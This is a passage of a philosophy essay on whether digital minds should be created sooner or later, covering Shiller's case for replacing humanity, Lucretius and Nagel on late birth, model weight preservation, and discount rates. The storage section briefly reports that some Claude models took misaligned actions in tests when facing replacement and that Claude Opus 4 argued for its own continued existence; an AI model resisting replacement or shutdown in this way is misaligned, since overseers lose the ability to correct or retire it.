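The same thought can be a reason not to create a mind at all. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues along these lines against creating "posthumans" with greater moral status or a greater capacity for well-being than ours. Once they existed, they could have the stronger claim to scarce resources, and we might have to give up what we need.

A's claim might add to the value of the outcome, or it might only give the owner a duty. The double weight works badly as a measure of value. In 2029, before either mind exists, a planner compares fifty years of A, worth 50 units, with twenty years of A followed by thirty of B, worth 20 + 45 = 65. She judges the second history better. In 2050 she gives A double weight and judges the first history better, although neither history has changed and she has learned nothing new. If one history is simply better than the other,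 that cannot depend on when she compares them.

One could reply that goodness is relative to a time or a population. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, tests whether relativist utilitarianism, average theories and critical-level theories can accommodate the intuition that creating people is neutral. But a duty seems to me a simpler explanation. From 2030 the owner can owe A something, as she can owe something to a person after making them a promise, and by creating A she may have taken on a special responsibility for A, much as parents do for a child.

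We could still treat the claim as a matter of value, since it may be bad in itself to cut short a life that could have continued. If so, the planner in 2029 should subtract something from the second history as well, and her ranking need not change between 2029 and 2050. But this badness would come from the interruption, so it would be the same for a mind started in 2130 and interrupted in 2150. Even the duty depends on whether A starts before or after the decision, and would be unchanged if both happened a century later.

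### Replacing humanity

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* applies similar reasoning to our whole species. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could fulfil. He concludes that once we can create artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should use our resources for them and arrange for humanity to die out.

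Shiller starts from the principle, which most people accept, that we should not improve our own lives if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who will live in them. He infers a second principle, that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make future generations much better off, again even if different individuals will exist. Someone might accept the first principle and reject the second on the grounds that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it. Shiller answers with the non-identity problem. If our choice determines who exists, we can hardly lower the well-being of any particular future person. We can only choose between a population with more well-being and one with less, so refusing the worse option is the same act as choosing the better one.

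One could still say that continuing to have children is humanity's normal course, and that we have no duty to leave it for something better. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, it is not obvious that we can identify a normal course. That reply seems doubtful here, because people have long been having children without any plan for the species.

He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial descendants for company. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but does not say that refusing would be wrong. In the machine example, he would leave A in storage and run a happier B. Nobody alive has to stop living, so the objections to interrupting A do not apply. He favors replacement because the later lives would be better or more numerous. If artificial lives were only as good as human ones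 and used as much energy, his argument would give no reason to switch.

Shiller considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial minds could be far more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. The second answer almost abandons his conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to very happy digital minds with giving them 99.99% and humans the rest. On the total view, the second policy is about 99.99% as good as the first, so the last step to human extinction would gain very little. They suggest that the second policy might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy so rich. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they do not explain how they reach the 90%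 figure.

Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created artificial minds. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a different proposal for artificial successors, Alexandre Erler doubts that a world of successors without consciousness would have much value. He thinks few of us would choose extra years of life as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we could achieve extraordinary things in them. Uncertainty about whether artificial successors would be conscious can reverse Shiller's ranking. If their lives would be twice as good as human ones, but had only a 40% chance of being conscious and were worth nothing otherwise, their expected value would be 80% of that of the human lives they replaced.

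A different reply draws on the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of conservatism, which was not about digital minds. Cohen thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Someone who applies this to humanity can accept that the artificial population would be better and still refuse to replace humanity with it. Shiller regards such attachment to our own kind as a likely source of bias, like favouring one's own sex or race, but Cohen's reason would apply equally to a society of digital minds that could replace itself with a happier one.

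## Whether an earlier start is better for the mind itself

Suppose there is only one program, which would produce one mind, Iris. Its owner can start it in 2030 or in 2130. Either way, Iris will live for fifty years, each worth one unit of welfare to her, and the choice makes no difference to anyone else. On a person-affecting view, the later start can be worse only if it is worse for Iris. Even people who reject that view may feel that a mind left in storage for a century is missing out.

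### Lucretius on the time before birth

Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about human beings. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, wanted to cure his readers of the fear of death. He told them that the ages before they were born had been nothing to them, and that the time after their death would be the same. If nobody minds the first period of nonexistence, he thought, it is unreasonable to mind the second.

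The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) distinguishes several readings of this argument. On one reading, Lucretius shows only that not existing is not a bad condition to be in. That seems right, but it is little comfort to someone who objects to death because it prevents more good life. Another reading concerns the length of a life, which could be longer if it ended later or began earlier. The book chapter *An asymmetry* puts the argument this way: if it is bad to die when we do rather than later, it is surely bad in the same way to be born when we are rather than earlier.

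Lucretius wanted his readers to conclude that neither the time before our birth nor the time after our death is bad for us. But his argument can be reversed. If an early death is bad for us because we lose the years after it, a late birth is bad because we lose the years before it. A mind that could have been started in 2030 but was started in 2130 would then seem to have lost a century.

In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that death is bad because of what it takes away. If being dead were itself the misfortune, Shakespeare would have suffered more of it than Proust, because he has been dead longer. But Nagel denies that a late birth takes anything away. A woman who dies at forty loses the years she could have gone on living, but she did not lose the centuries before her birth, because "anyone born substantially earlier than he was would have been someone else". His general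 rule is that one person's possible lives can branch from a shared beginning, but cannot start from different beginnings and arrive at the same end.

The rule is plausible for human beings, since a different date of conception almost always means a different egg and sperm. If it also applied to Iris, a start in 2030 would have produced some other mind, so she would have lost nothing by starting in 2130.

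### Spores and stored programs

When Nagel reprinted the essay in his book *Mortal Questions*, he added a note admitting that the argument troubled him. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested a case in which people develop from individual spores that have existed for an indefinitely long time. A spore left to itself hatches at most a hundred years before its permanent end. Then somebody discovers how to make spores hatch early, giving people thousands of years of active life. Anyone who had hatched naturally could now think that their own spore might have hatched thousands of years sooner.

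If so, being born late can deprive a person of many years of life. Nagel thought this would be a cause for regret, but that the regret would feel different from the fear of death. He concluded that his account of death as a loss of possibilities was incomplete, and that Lucretius's argument was still unanswered.

Frozen human embryos are already a little like the spores, since a clinic that thaws an embryo after twenty years could have thawed it after one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frederik Kaufman replies that an earlier thaw might produce the same human organism but not the same person. He thinks persons last through time by psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, belief and character that link one stage of a life to the next. So he holds that the time when a particular consciousness emerges is essential to the person.

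This reply is plausible for a child who could have grown up in 1930 or in 2030, with a different language, different friends and different memories. It works much less well for a sealed program. Iris would have the same memories in the same order whichever year she started, and psychological continuity depends on how the stages of her life are connected, not on when they occur. Kaufman's point is somewhat stronger if she is not sealed off, because a mind that learns from the people of 2130 could turn out very different from one that learned from the people of 2030. Even then, many of us would say that the same individual could have had either upbringing. One objection to Kaufman's approach in *Death, asymmetry and the psychological self* (2002) is that a psychological notion of the self does not capture all our intuitions about selfhood.

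Digital minds resemble the spores more than embryos do. By 2029 the owner has a file that contains everything specific to Iris, and when it runs depends only on the owner's decision. The file also seems to satisfy Nagel's rule, because a life starting in 2030 and a life starting in 2130 would both branch from it.

Philosophers disagree about what a digital individual is, but none of the main candidates is obviously tied to a date. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses these candidates in the case of chatbots. The individual might be the model, which does not change during a conversation. It might be the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. Or it might be the thread, the conversation itself, even if more than one model contributes to it. If Iris is a model, she is the same model at either date, and if she is an instance or a thread,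 the same model produces it from the same inputs.

*Against Coercion* (2026) notes that some philosophers hold a physical account of human identity over time, but it defends a psychological account for digital agents. If a physical account applied to Iris, the owner would have to use the same machine in 2130 as in 2030, which is awkward but possible. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists changes that raise doubts about whether a digital individual survives, such as a move to new hardware, an interruption or a change to the model's parameters. A delay before the first run involves none of these, as long as the owner looks after the machine.

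Iris seems to be the same mind whether she is started in 2030 or 2130, just as we say a concert held later than planned was postponed, not replaced by a different one. Someone might object that a run of a program is an event, and that an event in 2130 cannot be the one that would have happened in 2030. But if the date did fix who Iris is, the owner would be choosing between two minds, neither of whom could have lived at the other's date, and the later start would be worse for nobody.

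### More years, or the same years moved

The spore example shows that starting late can be a loss. But a spore's permanent end is fixed, so one that hatches earlier also lives longer, and the example doesn't establish that the early date itself is worth anything. The owner of Iris's program could face the same kind of choice if the machine will stop working in 2180 whatever happens.

| | Start | End | Years of life | Welfare |
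|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | 2130 | 2180 | 50 | 50 |
| Early start, same end | 2030 | 2180 | 150 | 150 |
| Early start, same length | 2030 | 2080 | 50 | 50 |

On the deprivation account, Iris's loss from starting late is the welfare she would have had minus the welfare she has. She loses 150 − 50 = 100 units compared with the second row, and 50 − 50 = 0 compared with the third. The 100 units come from the extra hundred years. If the machine could run until 2280, Iris could start in 2130 and still have those years.

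In ordinary life the two comparisons are easy to confuse. We naturally suppose that a person born twenty years earlier would have lived twenty more years by now, but she would probably also die about twenty years sooner.

Even when an earlier start does add years, most people don't seem to want it. In *Lucretian Puzzles*, Rabenberg (2021) hopes to live for another thousand years if they would be good ones, but does not hope to find that he has already lived for a thousand. He explains this without assuming that years added at the beginning of a life are worth less than years added at the end, or worth nothing. When he wrote, he had excellent evidence that he had existed for about thirty years and nine months. If he had existed for fifty, he would be badly wrong about his own life. He would have to wonder whether his parents were his parents, and where he had spent the missing decades. We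 have good reason to hope that we are not mistaken on that scale, and no similar reason to hope for a short future.

He allows that a thousand-year past might still be better for him. So our lack of interest in a longer past is poor evidence that extra early years would have no value, and we can keep the hundred units in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people who expect to die tomorrow would rather have a thousand years of glory behind them than fifty.

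Many people also care more about their future than about their past. In one of Rabenberg's examples, Jones wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had an agonising operation yesterday or he will have a less painful one today. He hopes he had the operation yesterday, although that would mean more pain in his life overall. Nagel later saw our different attitudes to birth and death as an example of this wider asymmetry, in a passage that *Death* (2013) quotes.

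If this bias counts for anything here, it can favour a later start. Suppose Iris's owner could start her in either 2030 or 2050. In 2060 she would have twenty years left if she had started in 2030 and forty if she had started in 2050, so she might well wish that she had started later. On the later schedule, however, she would not have been running in 2040 to make the comparison. The wish also depends on comparing the two lives in the same calendar year. If we compare them at the same age, the difference disappears, because on her tenth birthday she has forty years left whichever date the owner chose.

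### Limbo Man

The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a Limbo Man who has a fixed amount of good life to come. He would prefer to have some of it now, spend a long time in limbo without any experience, and then come back for the rest. He would gain no extra life, but he would delay the time at which his life is all over. Kamm thinks that we mind death partly because everything will be over for us, and that this is different from minding how much good life we lose.

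A later start would not give Limbo Man what he wants, even though a program that starts in 2130 ends a century later than one that starts in 2030. Suppose he is 49 and has one year left. If he goes into limbo for a century, his end is 101 years away instead of one. If Iris starts a century late, her end is still one year away when she is 49, and it is no further away at any other age either. The example therefore supports pausing a life partway through, if it supports anything, rather than delaying its start.

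Even that support is doubtful. An essay in the online magazine Berfrois gives two answers on behalf of deprivationism, the view that death is bad because of the good life it takes away. The first is that a last year now and a last year in a century differ in other ways, so deprivationists need not call them equally good or bad. The second is that Limbo Man is mistaken to prefer the pause, because it is better to spend his last year in familiar circumstances than in utterly alien ones. Both answers depend on differences in what the last year would be like. For a digital mind, we can remove those differences by sealing its surroundings and pausing them along with it. The last year is then the same either way, so if Limbo Man still prefers the pause, he must think that putting off the end is good for him whatever the year contains.

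Suppose he is right, and each year of not yet being over is worth even 0.001 units to him. A pause of 100,000 years would then add 100 units, twice the value of an entire fifty-year life like Iris's. He ought to choose this pause, followed by one more minute of life, over another fifty good years. Nagel thought that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying at once and dying after a twenty-year coma. It would be surprising if one minute of life at the end turned a worthless coma into a great benefit.

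The benefit could instead have a ceiling, so that extending an already very long pause adds almost nothing. But if there is no last date on which Limbo Man can return, one more year in limbo is still always slightly better than returning now. If he always waits for that reason, he never lives his last year.

A more modest claim is that the end of a life is bad in itself, beyond the loss of the years it prevents. *Kamm on the disvalue of death* (2015) rejects this and holds that death is bad only because the person misses the life that would have followed. But if the claim is true and an ending counts for −10, Iris's life comes to 50 − 10 = 40 units from either start date, since it ends once either way. To favour the later start, we would have to count a later ending as less bad simply because it is later, but not count later happiness as less good. If we discounted both alike, the earlier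 start would be better, because the life is good on balance.

Limbo Man may want his life not to be over by a certain year. On theories that tie welfare to the satisfaction of desires, a pause can then be good for him. But someone else might want her life to end by that year, so that she dies in the same decade as her friends, and a pause would be bad for her. In both cases, whether the pause is good or bad depends on what the person wants. The Limbo Man case probably can't establish more than this. A program that hasn't been started has no wants yet, so there are none that a later date could satisfy.

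### Models in storage

Companies already store AI models for long periods, although nobody has shown that any of these models has a mind. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of its models for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The commitment covers every model Anthropic has released publicly and every model it uses significantly inside the company from that date on.

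Anthropic will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses about the development and use of later models, but does not promise to act on them. A pilot interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced generally neutral remarks about retirement and a request to standardise the interviews. The company's reasons for the policy include users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and safety, because some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic mentions the models' own welfare last, as the most speculative reason.

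Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and others can apply for access. Anthropic also gave the model a place to publish weekly essays for at least three months, after it expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic says it remains uncertain about the moral status of its models, and it has not committed to doing the same for the others.

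Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest storing more than the weights of the most advanced AI systems. Ideally, developers would keep the full state of each running instance when it stops. If that costs too much, they should keep enough to reconstruct the state exactly, including the training data, random seeds and user inputs. Bostrom and Shulman think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on storage. People could then revive these systems later and give them better lives.

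They also see storage as a way to compensate early AI systems later. Developers may have to restrict these systems for public safety, and may owe them compensation for it. Compensating them could be dangerous while tight control is still needed, but if the systems' states survive, a later and safer society can do it.

This plan works only if the compensation goes to the individual society owes. If that individual is the model, keeping the weights may be enough. If it is a virtual instance, someone who loads the old weights in 2130 and starts a new conversation benefits a new instance. The instance from 2030 gets nothing unless its own state has survived, which is a good reason for Bostrom and Shulman's more expensive proposal.

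### What a century in storage could cost

A stored mind does not experience the time it spends in storage. Nagel writes that if we could freeze people without shortening their conscious lives, it would be inappropriate to pity "those who are temporarily out of circulation". Three hundred years of dormancy might seem to the sleeper like just a sudden change of scene. Bostrom and Shulman compare the survival of an emulated human being to waking from a coma. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on death suggests that we might enjoy breaks from life, like hibernating bears, while the world gets more interesting.

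Nagel also mentions that the sleeper's family and friends may have died, the language may have changed, and the comforts of a familiar place and culture would be gone. He thinks these disadvantages would not cancel the basic advantage of going on living, but they can still be large. Suppose a mind runs from 2030 to 2050, spends a century in storage and runs again from 2150 to 2180. Without the pause, its fifty years would be worth 50 units, or one unit per year. If loneliness reduces each of the first ten years after it wakes to 0.7 units, the total falls to 20 + 7 + 20 = 47. If generous compensation also raised each of the last twenty years to 1.25 units, the total would be 52, and the mind would be better off than without the pause.

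These losses and gains all occur while the mind is running. Storage might also harm a mind through events during the gap, if the mind had desires about them. In the debate about whether the dead can be harmed, George Pitcher argued that slander after my death harms me because it thwarts a desire I had while alive. But Ernest Partridge held that an event can harm a person by thwarting a desire only if she still has the desire when the event happens, and that the dead have no desires. This objection is weaker for a stored mind, because it will wake up with the desire intact. Similarly, we would say that a woman in a temporary coma still wants her daughter to be safe.

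But a pause harms the mind only through what would have gone differently without it. If the mind's friend falls ill in 2090 and the mind could have done nothing to help, the pause did no harm in that respect. An unfinished project that somebody else completes, or a promise with a deadline, is a better example of harm from the pause. The most direct example would be a frustrated desire to keep running. After Anthropic's announcement, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time to satisfy their wish for self-preservation. Another commenter expected this to cost almost as much as running them all the time and to bring few of the benefits. Occasional restarts would not make the time in storage any better or worse to live through, so they would help mainly if a model wanted them.

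It is hard to tell what preferences a model has, or whether they matter. In fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, whereas Opus 3 said in its interview that it was at peace with retirement. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias such answers. Bostrom and Shulman think it relatively clear that some current systems have functional preferences, meaning they behave as though they were pursuing goals, but much harder to tell whether they feel anything. Storage does not harm these systems if welfare requires consciousness and they have none, but it might harm them even without consciousness if satisfied preferences are enough for welfare.

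None of these drawbacks applies to Iris's century in storage before she starts, because in 2030 she has no friends to outlive and no work to leave unfinished. When she starts running in 2130, she might learn that her designers died before she could meet them, and be sorry about it. That would make her life a little worse than the 50 units we assumed, but only because they had died and she wanted to meet them.

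## A planner who discounts future minds

Suppose that a planner has many digital minds to start and can choose the date for each. She has a pure time preference of 1% a year, so every year of delay takes about 1% off the weight she gives a mind. If a mind's lifetime welfare is *w* and it starts *t* years from now, she counts it as

*w* ÷ 1.01ᵗ

A life that starts 100 years from now counts for about 0.37 of an equally good life that starts today. A life that starts 500 years from now counts for about 0.007, so one life that starts today outweighs about 140 equally good lives that start then.

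The rule favours delay when a mind will be miserable. Suppose one of the minds will have a lifetime welfare of −80. The planner counts this life as −80 if it starts now, about −30 if it starts in a century and about −0.6 if it starts in 500 years. If she can't prevent it, she will put it off for as long as possible, even though the delay makes the life no better for the mind. She would even choose 140 such lives in 500 years over one today. Anyone who likes discounting because it favours creating happy minds sooner has to accept these implications too.

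### What else goes into a discount rate

Economists seldom discount for time alone. Their usual tool is the social discount rate, the minimum riskless return that a public project must earn to be worth funding. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, explains the standard formula, which comes from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate, *δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

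Only *δ* corresponds to the planner's rule. If consumption grows by 2% a year and *η* is 1, the formula gives a discount rate of 2% even when *δ* is zero, because an extra pound does less good for richer people. That rate applies to pounds, whereas the planner's units already measure how well a life goes, so she has no reason to discount them for growth.

Opportunity cost is also a separate matter. Money invested at 2% grows about sevenfold in a century, so if the price of running a mind stays the same, waiting pays for seven minds instead of one. Even our planner should then wait, since seven lives at 0.37 each count for about 2.6, more than one life now. Waiting is attractive because it allows more minds, not because it makes each one more valuable. In *The Sooner the Better*, Saad agrees with Parfit that opportunity cost is a misleading argument for discounting, insofar as one can restate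 it without favouring any time.

Risk can also enter the formula through *δ*, just as the risk of losing a stored program lowers the expected value of running it later. In his work on climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference but kept a rate of 0.1% a year for the risk of human extinction. William Nordhaus used 1.5%. Mogensen notes that much of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions came from such choices.

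### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked for each part of the formula separately, and 180 respondents gave a figure for pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. About 38% chose a rate between zero and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore could not confirm the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim of a broad consensus for a rate of zero or nearly zero.

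The differences between these rates look small but have large effects over centuries.

| Rate of pure time preference | Weight of a life 100 years away | Weight of a life 500 years away | Lives in 500 years that equal one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most common answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% (median) | 0.61 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 1% (our planner) | 0.37 | 0.007 | 145 |
| 1.1% (mean) | 0.33 | 0.004 | 237 |
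| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 0.23 | 0.0006 | 1,710 |

In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues point out that economists may have no special expertise in the ethics of future generations. They gave the same survey to philosophers who had written about discounting. The philosophers' median rate was zero and their mean was 0.9%. Of those who answered, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. But only 15 of the 29 philosophers were willing to give any numbers, so these results come from very few people.

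Both surveys asked what rate an international organisation should use for public projects, not whether a later life is worth less. Nesje and colleagues report that the risk of extinction was the most frequent reason for a rate above zero in both groups, so some respondents who gave a positive rate were not endorsing pure time preference.

### Imagination and impartiality

Sidgwick, Cowen and Parfit deny that dates affect the value of welfare, but a planner who disagrees may want to know what mistake she has made. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. On his account, distant pleasures and pains seem faint to us, and we mistake that for unimportance.

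Lloyd doubts that this explains the preference for helping nearer strangers. In his main example, a woman trapped in a bunker can disable only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. It is hard to believe that they picture the 5,000 strangers much more vividly than the 6,000, especially if the two groups live in very similar towns. The reply seems fair, and it would also apply to two identical digital minds. But showing that a preference doesn't come from a particular error doesn't justify the preference.

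The philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time should not affect what we owe her, because it doesn't make her more deserving or her needs more pressing. John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian, also rejected pure time preference.

One defence of discounting works only within a single life. If a woman would rather have a pleasure this year than in ten years, and satisfying preferences is good for people, then perhaps the earlier pleasure is better for her, even if she can't justify the preference. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts this but notes that the argument doesn't apply between generations, which involve different people. It also doesn't apply between a mind in 2030 and a different mind in 2130. Neither lives both lives, so neither has a preference about which comes first that the planner could satisfy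 by discounting.

### Moving both histories

The planner can at least claim that her rule is consistent. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied how one might rank consumption programmes for an endless future, and one of his postulates was stationarity. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) gives the formal definition, in which ≽ means "ranks at least as high as":

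(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ≽ (*y*₁, *y*₂, …) if and only if (*z*, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) ≽ (*z*, *y*₁, *y*₂, …)

If we postpone two histories by one period and put the same thing, *z*, in front of both, their ranking should not change. Repeating this step a hundred times postpones them by a century.

Constant-rate discounting passes the test, because a delay of a century divides the value of every history by the same number, 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Take the earlier history of Anna, the digital mind and Ben, whose lives start in 2000, 2030 and 2060. In a rival history the dates are the same, but the mind is worse off and Ben is better off. A planner who makes the comparison in 2000 gets these figures:

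| | Anna | Digital mind | Ben | Total welfare | Discounted value | Discounted value if everything is a century later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 50 | 80 | 50 | 180 | 136.9 | 50.6 |
| Rival history | 50 | 50 | 85 | 185 | 133.9 | 49.5 |

She prefers the first history on either schedule, so her rule satisfies stationarity, which requires only that two histories keep their order when both move. But she also ranks each history above its own delayed copy (136.9 against 50.6, and 133.9 against 49.5). Her rule therefore violates time-shift invariance for the whole history, which requires each history to keep its value when it moves.

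Stationarity alone therefore doesn't support discounting. Adding up welfare without discounting also satisfies stationarity when histories are finite, and *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) lists the equal treatment of generations as a separate axiom compatible with stationarity. Koopmans showed that stationarity and his other postulates imply impatience for broad classes of programmes, but his result concerns infinite futures.

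*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) follows the economist Yoram Halevy in deriving stationarity from two simpler principles. The first is that preferences don't depend on the calendar, so a planner who faces the same choice a century later ranks the options in the same way. The second is that she sticks to her plans. The first principle matters here because it shifts the planner's date along with the history's. She values the delayed history at 50.6 in 2000 because it is far away from her, but she would value it at 136.9 if she made the calculation in 2100.

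If two planners who live a century apart give the same history different numbers, each number may correctly reflect how much that planner cares, but it is hard to see how the difference could be a fact about the history's value in itself, since they can't both be right about how good it is. Mogensen reports Broome's observation that one could avoid this by discounting neutrally, for instance by counting from a fixed date that every planner uses. The planners would then agree, but a good life that began in 1530 would be worth about 145 times as much as an equally good one that began in 2030, and I doubt that many defenders of discounting believe that.

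### Arrow and excessive sacrifice

Economists who defend pure time preference often argue that without it, people now might have to give up almost anything for those who come later, because a small benefit that continues far into the future can eventually outweigh any sacrifice today. Mogensen cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who found that with an endless future and no pure time preference, the best policy would be to save at least two-thirds of income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

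Digital minds could make the problem worse, because they may be cheap to run in large numbers. Suppose that giving up one happy life now would allow ten equally happy digital lives in 500 years. Without a discount, the planner should make the sacrifice. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the ten lives together count for only about 7% as much as the one life now, so she need not make it.

However, discounting is a poor way to limit sacrifice because the discount doesn't depend on how large the sacrifice is. If someone could give up 1 unit of welfare today to spare a mind 80 units of misery in 500 years, the planner would count the misery as about 0.6 units and advise against the sacrifice, even though 1 unit is not an excessive amount to give up. If the worry is that morality demands too much of us, we can limit how much anyone has to give up without discounting later lives. And when the only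 choice is whether to run a sealed life in 2030 or 2130, nobody makes any sacrifice, so Arrow's argument gives no reason to prefer the earlier date.

### Partiality towards nearer generations

Mogensen has a better answer to Caney. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but he doesn't think they have a lower moral status or that everyone else should care more about her. We could care more about nearer generations in the same way. He calls his version discounting for kinship. Most of us think we may, and perhaps must, give special weight to our children, somewhat less to our grandchildren, and less still to more distant descendants. Time matters only because later descendants are usually more distant relatives.

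Lloyd thinks that closeness in time itself strengthens our duties, regardless of kinship, a view he calls "Robust Temporalism". His reason is that people who live at nearly the same time can influence mostly the same future events, so their regions of moral concern largely overlap.

Neither of them supports a constant 1% a year. Parfit had objected that we should not give even our most distant descendants less weight than strangers alive today. Mogensen accepts this limit. Under it, a discount of 1.5% a year over 500 years would require us to value one of our own over 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that a future person's weight should probably never fall below 1/500. A large enough future population could still outweigh the present at that level, so discounting for kinship doesn't remove Arrow's worry about sacrifice.

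Lloyd objects that, under any constant discount rate, we should save one person today rather than a billion people sufficiently far in the future. At 1% a year, that happens after about 2,100 years. So he thinks the weight we give to future people should level off above zero.

This creates a problem that constant discounting avoids. Suppose the weight after t years is 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1.01ᵗ, which falls towards 0.2 but never below it. The planner can run a mind with 50 units of welfare at one date or a mind with 70 units fifty years later. If the first date is today, the options count as 50 and about 48, so she prefers the earlier mind. If the first date is 500 years away, they count as about 10.3 and 14.2, so she prefers the later one. As the first date approaches, she will switch to preferring the earlier mind, although she has learned nothing new.

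Lloyd thinks duties can change like this. He imagines a man whose wife is an archaeologist and who knows that after her death he will marry a cancer researcher. The man may have good reason now to commit his charitable foundation permanently to a museum, and good reason later to wish he hadn't. Mogensen adds that in a society, different people with different loyalties make the later decisions, so we shouldn't expect those decisions to fit with ours.

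These replies are plausible because they concern what particular people have reason to do. The archaeologist's work does not become less valuable when her husband remarries. Similarly, the planner's getting closer to both minds doesn't make the one with 70 units worse than the one with 50. Partiality may explain why we favour early minds, but it doesn't make them any better in themselves.

### Are digital minds our kin?

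Mogensen uses "kinship" for whatever relationships give us reasons to be partial to people we recognise as family. He leaves open what those relationships are and doesn't tie them to genes. Some people might come to regard an emulation of their daughter as family, but it is less clear that they would see a commercial system that way.

If digital minds are not our kin, discounting for kinship gives no reason to favour those created in 2030 over those created in 2130, because it doesn't apply to strangers. Mogensen avoids a similar result for human beings by considering what the whole world community should do together. In his example, two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, can save two people only by acting together. They have most reason to save Hiroko's son and Nadezhda's daughter rather than a third person, although neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child. All future human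 beings will be descendants of people alive now, so none of them are strangers to humanity as a whole. This leaves open whether machines built by those descendants would also count as kin.

Our kinship with digital minds would not correlate closely with when they start running. A program that someone wrote in 2029 has the same maker whether it first runs in 2030 or 2130, so the delay doesn't make it a more distant relative. If digital minds design their own successors, many generations could pass within a year, and a mind ten generations removed from us might start running before our grandchildren are born.

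Lloyd says his argument gives no reason to discount our duties to mere moral patients, who matter morally but have no duties themselves, because only moral agents have regions of moral concern. A digital mind that could feel pleasure but couldn't deliberate would be such a patient. The argument better supports favouring an early start if the mind is a capable agent, but Lloyd's main claim is about saving people. When he applies it to future people who may never exist, he grants for the sake of argument that the duty to create good lives is as strong as the duty to save lives. The planner would have to defend that assumption before using partiality to decide when to create digital minds.

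### Welfare alone, or welfare and birth dates

If the planner still thinks that the date affects the value of a life and not only her reasons, she has to give up welfarism, the principle that the ranking of outcomes depends only on people's welfare, which many economists accept. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995) compared ways of ranking outcomes in which the number of people, their lifetime welfare, the length of their lives and their dates of birth can all vary. They proved that social discounting is impossible in a welfarist framework. The basic reason is that a welfarist must rank two outcomes equally if the same people live in both and are equally well off, even if some of the births come later in one of them, while a discounter ranks them differently.

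Their argument for a particular family of welfarist rules relies on an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. Suppose we compare two outcomes in 2050, and some people died before then after living the same lives in both. Under the axiom, how well those people lived must not affect which outcome is better. The average view violates this axiom because, on that view, whether a new mind improves the world can depend on how well dead people lived. For example, if Anna, now dead, is the only person who has lived so far, adding a mind with a welfare of 60 would raise the average if her welfare was 50 but lower it if hers was 90.

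The axiom doesn't let the planner ignore the past of minds that are still running. On a critical-level view, letting A from the earlier example run for its full fifty years is better than replacing it with an equally happy B after twenty. If the planner looked only at the remaining thirty years, she would miss the difference. Blackorby and colleagues also conclude that history must matter to some extent. Their rules are critical-level views in a general form, which can give the same gain more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off.

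*Birth-Date Dependent Population Ethics* (1997) develops principles that let birth dates matter. It weakens the Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The weaker version applies only when everyone who lives in both outcomes has the same birth date in each. If the planner can make a mind happier without changing when it starts, she must still count that as an improvement. But if the happier life would also start later, the weaker principle doesn't determine which outcome is better, so she can discount the later life.

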